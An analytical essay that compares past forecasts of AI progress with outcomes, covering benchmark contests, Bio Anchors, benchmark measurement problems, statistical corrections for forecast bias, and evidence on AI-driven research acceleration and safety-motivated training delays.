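Some forecasters who thought AI was coming soon have moved their dates later. In August 2025, the Metaculus community's date for "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028.

Much of that shift could have happened without anyone becoming more pessimistic. If the chance of the event is the same every month, the median stays the same number of months ahead until the event happens. In August 2025 it was 20 months ahead, and 20 months from July 2026 is March 2028. Only the remaining five months of the shift would then reflect a change of mind. Even so, a crowd that had been too cautious should have moved its date closer during a year of such fast progress on tests.

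The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who used the group's record at the end of 2025 to correct its forecasts would have moved them later, which was the wrong direction for the next few months.

The choice of forecasters matters at least as much as when the forecasts are checked. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists forecasts of artificial general intelligence that range from Elon Musk's, by the end of 2026, to the median of 2040 in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Metaculus gave a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a survey with more such respondents will produce higher forecasts and fewer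 underestimates.

The forecasts in the 2021 benchmark contest and the virology survey were thus conservative, but AI 2027 as a whole was not, and Anthropic's forecast probably was not either. Correcting Anthropic's date based on the virologists' errors would move it even earlier, but Anthropic's own record so far suggests moving it later.

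## Why forecasts have been too low in some cases and too high in others

Here are the main forecasts in the seven cases, with their outcomes as of December 2026:

| Quantity | Forecaster | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best score by June 2023 | Hypermind forecasters | 2 years | 21% | 69.6% | Too low |
| Doctored images, best score by June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | 1 year | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
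| MATH, second attempt at June 2023 | Steinhardt | 1 year | 73% | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
| 80% time horizon for hacking, April 2026 | AISI's eight-month doubling time, extended | 7 months | 29 minutes | About 2 hours | Too low |
| Zero Energy range | AISI | Models released in 2026 | No model solves it | Two models solved it, with a setup error in their favour | Probably too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey; statistical model | 1 year | 62%; 66% | 82% | Too low |
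| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI 2027's security supplement | 8 months | 80% | 82% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey; statistical model | 1 year | 88%; 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Fully automated advanced cyber attack | NCSC | To 2027 | 25–35% | Unclear | Perhaps too low |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 68 experts and superforecasters | More than 5 years | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low |
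| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 77 experts and superforecasters | Months | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| Automated coding | AI 2027 | Under 2 years | Start of 2027 | Progress at 65–90% of the scenario's pace | Probably too high |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | About 2 years | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet | Probably too high |

The largest underestimates are of test scores. The laboratory forecast of what people could do with AI's help was far too high. The two forecasts in which AI takes over whole jobs within about two years were probably far too high as well.

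This pattern has exceptions. Forecasts were too high for two tests, SWE-bench Verified and the doctored images. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is very different from a test score, by almost half. The claim that people overestimate uplift in the laboratory is based on only one trial.

### Causes of low forecasts

The best-documented cause of low forecasts is an out-of-date starting point. A forecaster who adds a sensible amount of progress to an old score ends up too low by however much the score has already risen. This may explain about half of the survey's Cybench error and between half and four-fifths of its virology error. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to testing this effect, because the same people forecast MATH scores around July and again around October. The superforecasters' July forecasts, which didn't allow for Google's Minerva,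 were much lower than their October ones. But by October they had also had time to read about the failure of the 2021 forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* quotes a participant who took that failure "as a warning to not underestimate future progress", so the starting score was not the only thing that had changed.

People also blame low forecasts on treating exponential growth as linear. Erdil gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Extending their answers at a constant rate put human-level AI a century or more away. If the experts had said a tenth of the way, the rest would take 180 years at that rate, but about 17 if the distance covered doubled every five years.

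The 2021 MATH forecasters did not assume straight-line growth. Their forecasts rose by 8 points in the second year, 10 in the third and 21 in the fourth. In log odds, which turn an S-shaped curve into a straight line, they rose by between 0.5 and 0.9 every year, a reasonable pattern for a benchmark score. The actual score rose by 2.6 in log odds in the first year, when Minerva came out, and by 0.8 in the second. The second-year rise was about the yearly pace they had expected, so almost all of their two-year error came from the first-year jump. For Cybench, Epoch AI found that many respondents hadn't extended a trend of any shape. It is conjecture that straight-line thinking caused the errors in these cases, though it may well distort longer forecasts.

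Weak elicitation is a better explanation of the MATH jump. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) recalled that when the contest opened, the only published results came from GPT-2 trained on such problems and GPT-3 shown a few examples. Nobody had reported results from prompting a model to reason in steps or taking the most common of many answers. The 6.9% record was therefore a poor guide to what the technology could already do. The same commenter pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on a new benchmark may be very low mostly because few people have tried to raise them. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond AI.

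Fixed token budgets are a form of weak elicitation, and testers can measure their effect by changing the budget while keeping the model the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They raised the token budget, condensed earlier text so that a model could keep working, and let models submit more than one answer. Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and very hard mathematics.

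If AISI projects a score under its 2.5-million-token cap and later measures it under the same cap, the cap lowers both numbers, so it doesn't necessarily make the forecast too low. But the capped projection underestimates what an attacker with a normal budget could do. That error grows with each year of the forecast, because the cap holds newer models back more.

A change of method can also make AI progress faster than the earlier trend. After reasoning models arrived in late 2024, forecasts from trends fitted mostly to earlier models were too low. The evidence that reasoning models caused this is mainly timing, and the dates don't match closely, since Ho and colleagues put the break in their capability trend at April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for reasoning models, which probably lowered their forecasts for both Cybench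 and SWE-bench Verified, but their SWE-bench Verified forecast was still too high.

The last possible cause of error is assuming that there will be no breakthrough. The NCSC stated this assumption in January 2024, and it probably held. Forecasters more often make it without saying so, by working from a list of what AI can do today. Erdil criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the roughly 20% of American work, by wages, that language models could affect. It assumes that automating 23% of that would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of work, and then applies a modest cost saving. It leaves out tasks that AI learns to do later in the decade. Most of the ten years are still to come, so nobody knows yet whether the estimate is too low. The flaw should also matter less in a two-year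 forecast, because AI's abilities have less time to change.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"), gave a median date of about 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Its horizon was much longer than two years, but reviewers have traced its error to a single input more precisely than anyone has for the shorter forecasts.

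Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra estimated how many operations AGI would take by making several guesses and averaging them with weights. One guess used the computing power of a human brain. Another used all the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If the gap is N powers of ten, and effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then

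years to AGI = N / log₁₀(g)

where g is the growth in computing power times the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. A later review, which used data from Epoch AI, puts the improvement at about 200% a year.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing power newer methods needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less computing power, which they summarised as a halving every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year, more than twice Cotra's figure. She deliberately chose a lower figure because large groups of researchers had worked directly on this narrow, well-defined problem, while nobody could yet work directly on the efficiency of training AGI. She also thought AGI might need progress on several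 separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

An improvement of 30% a year means the computing power needed halves every 32 months. At 200% a year, it halves about every seven and a half months. Cotra's estimate was therefore off by a factor of about four. A factor of two came from her own adjustment, and another factor of two came from the paper's figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements.

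The effect on the date is large because growth compounds. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions implied effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in reality, and that the gap to AGI was about twelve powers of ten. With constant growth, crossing it takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Correcting only the algorithmic figure raises 3.6 to 8.3 and gives 13 years. So one number accounts for about 85% of the difference. (The real model let growth rates change over time, so these figures don't reproduce its dates.)

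Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the model's other three main inputs, but the model used a single rate for it, with no range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that such fixed values made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

The smaller errors in Bio Anchors also happened to be in the same direction. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a critical reply, notes that such estimates usually work because errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. If all five errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 32.

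Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) updated the model's growth rates, which brought the forecast forward to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 only by also assuming that the AI of late 2024 could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole shift to the growth rates, which overstates their effect. The growth rates are measured, but Crox concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data.

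Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress will be too low if the developers with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, because researchers will credit some of the algorithms' contribution to computing power. It will be too high if small developers have the best algorithms.

Shorter forecasts offer some evidence that computing power alone is a poor guide to capability. Pimpale and colleagues backtested predictions made through Chatbot Arena ratings. The typical error was 19.7 points when they started from training compute, about twice the error when they started from release date. They suggest that release date worked better because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But it lost this advantage when they predicted scores directly, without the ratings.

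*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* faults the Bio Anchors approach itself. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Bio Anchors did not cover. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change made little difference across twelve powers of ten. Both views can be right, because the importance of the change depends on the length of the forecast. A commenter on the critical reply estimated that it was worth about two years of progress, which is minor in a thirty-year forecast but would double the progress in a two-year one.

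It was also unclear beforehand which way Bio Anchors would err. The blog Cold Takes warned that it could be too aggressive, because it treated computing power as the only major obstacle. Its date of 2050 has not yet been proven wrong, since AGI has not clearly arrived, and it is close to the median of 2047 in the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite. Only the growth rates in Bio Anchors have clearly turned out too low.

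### Causes of high forecasts

Among the errors that make forecasts too high, the one with the most evidence is assuming that a model that does well on a test will be as useful in real work. Someone using a model in a laboratory still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the work. The people who forecast the results of the laboratory trial seem to have allowed too little for this.

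Benchmark tasks also differ from real work in AI research. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a machine-learning engineering benchmark, have clear feedback and seldom require a model to do several things in parallel, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code. AI beat the expert reference solution on RE-Bench in 2025, but nobody automated machine-learning engineering that year.

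Physical and organisational obstacles are harder to identify. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing a wedding for 100. By August, she reports in Planned Obsolescence, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but she could find no clear case of it organising such a party. The necessary capabilities all seemed to exist. Perhaps AI can't yet combine them reliably, or perhaps nobody wants to pay for the setup and computing power required. The wedding is better evidence of an obstacle, because planners would have a commercial reason to automate one, and Cotra considers AI very far from being able to do it. But she had called the wedding unlikely, so that forecast was not too high.

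Money is often the obstacle in the fastest scenarios. Crox estimates that computing power can grow at its current pace only until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. That may delay the progress some forecasts predict, but it can't explain why progress was already behind AI 2027's schedule in 2025.

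Forecasts come out too high when a benchmark is near its ceiling because each further point takes more progress. On SWE-bench Verified, going from o3's 71.7% to the survey's median forecast of 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log odds. The same gain would take a model from 44% to 69%, which is 25 points rather than 16. If a tenth of the problems were faulty and impossible to pass, the ceiling would be 90%, and getting from 71.7% to 88% would take more than twice as much progress. Epoch AI put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10% and doubted that they had held scores to about 80%. If the share were larger, the ceiling would explain more of the overestimate. Some respondents had argued instead that benchmarks are solved quickly once scores start to climb, which is often true in the middle of the range.

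Forecasts can also be too high because they start from the best result among many. Suppose ten equally good models would each average 60% on a test, with random variation of about 4 points. The best of the ten will typically score about 66%, with the extra 6 points due to luck. Starting a forecast from 66% does no harm if the outcome is also the best of ten, since the outcome will include similar luck, but it inflates the forecast if the outcome is scored by a stricter rule. For example, survey respondents reasoned from o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified, although only first attempts counted. Their written explanations are direct evidence of this error for that benchmark, but it is a guess that the same error affected other forecasts.

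Developers also train models for particular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, respondents gave this as a reason to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. They were right about the training, but their forecasts were still too high. On Cybench, developers' new interest in hacking skill may have helped make the forecasts too low. Training for a benchmark therefore does not consistently push forecasts of its score in one direction. It is more likely to mislead people who treat the score as a measure of general skill, because the score can rise without the skill improving. None of the published results separates gains in score from gains in general skill, so how much this matters is conjecture.

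Forecasters' interests may also affect their forecasts. Anthropic sells AI, and telling the White House that powerful AI is near makes its own work sound important, but it also sees its models before anyone else does. Crox describes Anthropic as having moved from expressing wide uncertainty towards saying that AGI will happen soon, and suggests that people who work on AI risk consider doing the same. This is evidence that people think about a forecast's effect when they decide how to present it, but it doesn't show that anyone changed an estimate.

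Interests can also push forecasts down. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that institutions encourage long, careful reports whose conclusions don't shock them, even when everyone involved is sincere. Nobody has measured this effect either.

### Changing tests and a few dominant sources

Some of the trends that forecasters extend may partly result from how people measure them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones, concluded that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026. The paper is a single-author preprint. Costa picked the systems by hand, so the paper's percentages describe that sample and not the whole field.

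Costa writes a benchmark score as, in simplified form,

score = h_v(θ; p, r, j) + ε

A benchmark score depends on the model's ability, the version of the benchmark, the prompting and surrounding software, the budget of tokens or computing power, the marking method and random error. A forecaster who extends a line through past scores usually treats every rise as a rise in ability. But scores can also rise because testers increased the budget, improved the prompting or software, or switched to another version of the benchmark.

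METR's time horizons illustrate the effect of a new version. In January 2026 METR moved from one set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, to another, 1.1. Costa compared seven models that had results on both and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β · log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new tasks multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, and the doubling time stays the same. The estimate of β was 1.206, so each doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one. A trend that doubled every 7 months on the old tasks would double every 5.8 months on the new ones, with the same models and the same release dates. Over two years, the horizon would grow almost 18-fold instead of 11-fold. Anyone who combined early models' results on the old tasks with later models' results on the new ones could mistake the change of tasks for an acceleration.

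This estimate is rough because it uses only seven models. The 95% interval for β runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new tasks may have barely changed the doubling time or may have shortened it from 7 months to 5. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. Neither version gives the true trend, but the faster one is the better estimate if the old tasks were too short to measure the newest models' gains.

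The choice of scale can have a similar effect. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in log odds, gains on the two tests were almost equal, with a slope of 0.98. Measured in percentages, the slope was 1.31, so a 10-point gain on MMLU went with a 13-point gain on MMLU-Pro. A chart in percentages that switched from MMLU to MMLU-Pro would therefore steepen by about a third even if progress had not sped up.

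A contest's rules can determine whether a forecast is too high or too low. Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 was slightly too high. *AI forecasting two years in* notes that the paper that set that year's record also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points. That improvement didn't count because it relied on training data that the rules excluded. If the rules had allowed that data, the same forecast would have been too low.

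Much of the evidence also comes from one source. METR time horizons make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, or 73%. The audit's concentration index, the sum of the squares of each source's share, is 0.542, slightly higher than the 0.5 that two equally large sources would give. The 73% probably exaggerates METR's dominance, because the audit counts each of 26 models twice, once for its METR horizon at a 50% success rate and once at 80%. If each model counted once, METR's share would still be 58%. The METR results are also not independent of each other. If METR's long tasks happen to suit AI, every recent model's horizon will be too high, and the trend will look both steep and consistent.

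METR's doubling time for software agrees with AISI's for hacking, but this is only partly reassuring. AISI used its own tasks but METR's method, as did Lyptus and AI 2027, so a flaw in the method would affect all four.

Forecasts like Bio Anchors, which predict capability from computing power, are harder still to check. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose their training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models in the audit has a METR horizon. The audit has no training-compute figures for closed models released in 2026, so an outsider could not currently repeat the sort of check that exposed the 30% figure in Bio Anchors for those models.

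## Whether a current estimate should be raised, and by how much

Past errors justify raising today's estimates only if they went mostly in one direction, they concern the same quantity as the new forecast, forecasters have not already corrected for them, and their causes are still present. Forecasts of hacking tests come closest to meeting all four conditions, but even for these, the record supports a small upward correction at most, along with a wider range.

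### The four conditions

Past forecasts missed in both directions. Of the 13 compared in the previous section, five were too low or probably too low, and six were too high or probably too high. Among forecasts of test results alone, five were too low and three too high. If each of those eight misses had been equally likely to go either way, at least five would have been too low about 36% of the time. The low misses were larger. The two-year MATH forecast made in 2021 was 21%, nearly 49 points below the actual June 2023 score of 69.6%, while the survey's SWE-bench Verified forecast was about seven points too high. But the 13 forecasts are not a random sample, and the 2021 contest became well known partly because its forecasters did so badly.

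The second condition rules out many corrections. Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test but overestimated it in Active Site's laboratory trial, so their error on the test is no reason to raise forecasts of laboratory results.

Forecasters differ in how far they have already corrected their estimates. AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also surprised many people. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. Anthropic had the data and came closer than Greenblatt, which suggests that low forecasts come more from missing information than from habitual caution.

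Some causes of low estimates are easier to remove than others. An out-of-date starting score stops mattering once someone publishes the current one, as SecureBio now does for virology. But companies also hold models that outsiders have never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to Zvi, the acceleration shows clearly only when the data include such models. A forecaster who works from public releases therefore starts from a level below what companies already have. This doesn't affect a forecast of what the public will be able to use in 2028, as long as the gap between internal and public models stays the same, but a forecast of what the companies themselves will have by then will be too low by the length of the gap.

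### Counting one surprise, or one acceleration, more than once

Ten misses with a common cause are much weaker evidence than ten separate ones. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, then n errors are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten misses count as 1.8, and no number of misses can ever count as more than two. Sarma and colleagues give a social reason to expect such correlations, since forecasters and AI companies share networks and incentives.

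About three surprises account for most of the large underestimates. Minerva explains the MATH miss and the low first forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Reasoning models contributed to the misses on Cybench and the virology test. The two models AISI tested in spring 2026 exceeded its trend for hacking. If each surprise had been equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, all three would have fallen above it one time in eight.

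That calculation may overstate the evidence for a bias, because a record score can jump but can never fall, and in a disappointing year it just improves little or not at all. A forecaster whose medians were right could therefore make many small overestimates and a few huge underestimates. That forecaster would need a longer upper tail, because raising the median would make the forecast worse in a typical year.

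Adjusting the trend itself can also cause double counting. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, which raises projected growth over two years from 8-fold to 34-fold. A reader who notices that the eight-month forecast was too low might shorten the new doubling time in the same proportion, to about 2.8 months, which raises two-year growth to roughly 400-fold. But the 4.7-month estimate already includes the acceleration that made the old forecast too low, so shortening it again assumes a second acceleration of the same size.

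AISI's frontier estimate of about 2 hours in April 2026 was 1.4 doublings above a trend of doubling every 4.7 months. A forecast that starts from 2 hours already includes those 1.4 doublings, so adding them to future growth would assume a second jump of the same size.

Raising AISI's February trend based on METR's finding would involve little or no double counting, because the finding compares progress since October 2025 with the period before, and AISI's trend rests mostly on models from before then. Raising a trend fitted only to models from 2026 would count the recent progress twice.

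### A correction worked out on four benchmarks

The AI Digest survey for 2025 included four benchmarks scored in percentages, which can be used to calculate a correction. Percentage points are a poor unit near 100%, so the errors here are in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 90% has 2.20, so going from 80% to 90% is as big a step as going from 50% to 69%. The error is the log-odds of the result minus the log-odds of the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

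| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The mean error is +0.27 in log-odds. Adding that to a new forecast raises 50% to 57% and 90% to 92%. Taken at face value, the survey supports this correction.

The mean is also compatible with no bias, because its standard error is about 0.34, larger than the mean itself. With only four results, the 95% interval runs from −0.81 to +1.35, so the corrected forecast could be anywhere from 31% to 79%. The mean falls to +0.02 if Cybench is excluded and rises to +0.54 if SWE-bench Verified is excluded instead. It would have been +0.19 with the OSWorld score that Epoch AI first recorded, 66.3%, rather than the revised one.

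The four errors are also correlated, because the same people made all the forecasts in the same weeks and the same few companies built the leading models. This makes the errors more alike, so their spread understates the uncertainty about their mean. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.76.

A cautious reader would apply only part of the correction. Suppose that before seeing the survey, the reader thought a general bias was as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting that belief and the survey result by their precision, and ignoring the correlation, gives an estimated bias of about +0.12. This raises the 50% forecast to 53%, a change that would affect few decisions.

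These figures are for one-year forecasts. If respondents underestimated the pace of progress, the error would roughly double over two years, to +0.54, and a 50% estimate would become 63%. If they instead started from outdated scores, the error would be the same at any horizon. The outdated Cybench figure suggests that some of the error came from old scores. Adding the gain respondents expected to the correct starting score cuts the Cybench error to +0.57 and the mean error to +0.15.

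The correction would also have made a forecast outside its own field less accurate. In the laboratory trial, it would have raised the forecast for novices with AI from 27% to about 33%, but the result was 5.2%.

### Raising the estimate, widening the range and planning for more

A reader who worries that a forecast is too low can raise its central estimate, widen its range, or leave the forecast alone and plan for a high value. People often treat these as the same, but each requires different evidence.

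The survey supports widening the range more than raising the estimate, because widening requires only that past errors were large, not that they leaned one way. The typical miss on the four benchmarks was about 0.65 in log-odds, equivalent to forecasting 50% and getting a result of 34% or 66%. The 2021 contest and AISI's overtaken trend also support widening the range.

Planning for a high value requires no error at all, only unequal costs. Let q be the level of capability that an organisation prepares for, and F(q) the probability that the actual level turns out no higher than q. Each unit of capability beyond the plan costs u, because the organisation is under-prepared, and each unit of unneeded preparation costs o. Raising the plan by one small step saves u with probability 1 − F(q) and wastes o with probability F(q). The step is worth taking until the two balance:

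u(1 − F(q)) = o·F(q), so F(q) = u / (u + o)

If under-preparing costs four times as much as over-preparing, F(q) is 4/5, and the organisation should plan for the 80th percentile of its forecast.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a paper on how to score single-number forecasts, shows that the same percentile remains the best choice if losses are proportional to the forecast's error on any increasing scale of capability. An organisation therefore need not decide whether its losses are proportional to the error in doublings or in hours. The rule changes if losses grow with the square of the error.

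AISI's 4.7-month doubling time gives 5.1 doublings in two years. If the true number follows a bell curve centered on 5.1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 80th percentile is 5.1 + 0.84 × 1.5, or about 6.4 doublings. The standard deviation is an assumption made for illustration, and it means the doubling time has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 3.6 and 6.7 months.

| Cost of under-preparing compared with over-preparing | Percentile to plan for | Growth in time horizon over two years |
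|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33rd | 22-fold |
| The same | 50th | 34-fold |
| Twice as much | 67th | 54-fold |
| Four times as much | 80th | 82-fold |
| Nine times as much | 90th | 130-fold |

An organisation that plans for 82-fold growth expects to over-prepare four times in five, and accepts this because it considers over-preparing less harmful than under-preparing. Its plan does not imply that the 34-fold forecast is biased.

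The ratio is hard to choose. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught out by a dangerous capability does much more harm than building tests for it too early. They also set out the opposing case, that money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones, and that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones or cripple the defensive use of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because they are diffuse, and an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The ratio should therefore be set for each decision rather than built into the forecast. A government might reasonably plan for the 90th percentile when it funds testing and for the median when it considers banning a product.

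If someone passes on a planning figure as if it were a forecast, the next person may raise it a second time. Suppose an analyst reports 82-fold growth without saying that it is the 80th percentile, and an official takes it for the median and raises it by the same rule. The official then plans for 197-fold growth, roughly the 95th percentile. That would make sense only if under-preparing were about 20 times as harmful as over-preparing.

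### Reasons to expect faster progress

The 4.7-month trend could soon change. The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does part of the work of AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

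Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because it tunes them less to benchmarks than its rivals do. For a forecast of the best model from any company, 1.4 is more relevant.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, and that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Redwood Research had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by about 70%, which is close to the doubling of pace that accompanied the reported twelvefold gain in productivity. But the staff's estimates are probably inflated, as self-reports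 have been in other studies of AI-assisted work.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff also disagreed somewhat among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would help other companies go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. By his account, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further by default.

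If a 1.4-fold faster pace carried over fully to hacking, two years would bring 7.1 doublings instead of 5.1, and growth would be about 140-fold instead of 34-fold. At twice the pace, growth would be almost 1,200-fold. Nobody has shown that a faster pace carries over to hacking. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which include many hacking tests but little of what a novice does in a laboratory.

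### Reasons to expect slower progress

Power and chips, the most familiar limits, may not constrain AI training by 2028. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses projecting that the computing power used for the largest training runs will keep growing until around 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They also cite some experts who expect diminishing returns before then.

Money could run short sooner. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026 and that lenders have become more selective. Over three months, the credit-risk premium rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which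 rents out computing power, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. More expensive credit in late 2026 would mainly affect data centres still to be built, so its effect on AI models might appear towards the end of a two-year forecast. It would hurt companies that depend on outside finance more than those with steady profits.

Developers have also begun to slow their own work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but Anthropic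 is also moving more than 100 people from other work to safety and security.

Six weeks is about a third of a doubling at AISI's rate. If every developer lost six weeks and recovered none of that time, two-year growth would fall from 34-fold to about 28-fold. An industry-wide delay of 4.7 months would halve the forecast. The announced delay therefore changes the forecast only slightly, and it matters more as a sign that longer delays could follow.

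Amodei wants a law to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up, though he opposes stopping development altogether. UA.News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so a binding American limit is far from certain. Investors may resist a slowdown less than people assume. Only 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság, so slower development could improve its profits. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence of the cause.

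Forecasts can also help cause such delays. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions influence funding and regulation, which in turn affect the progress being predicted. If companies or governments slow down because of a forecast of very fast progress, that forecast may turn out too high even though it was right about what would otherwise have happened.

### The range of plausible outcomes

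Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030, and they find little agreement among experts about which outcome is most likely. They use four OECD scenarios. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 still does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that lacks robust ways to learn new skills. If it continues, AI completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

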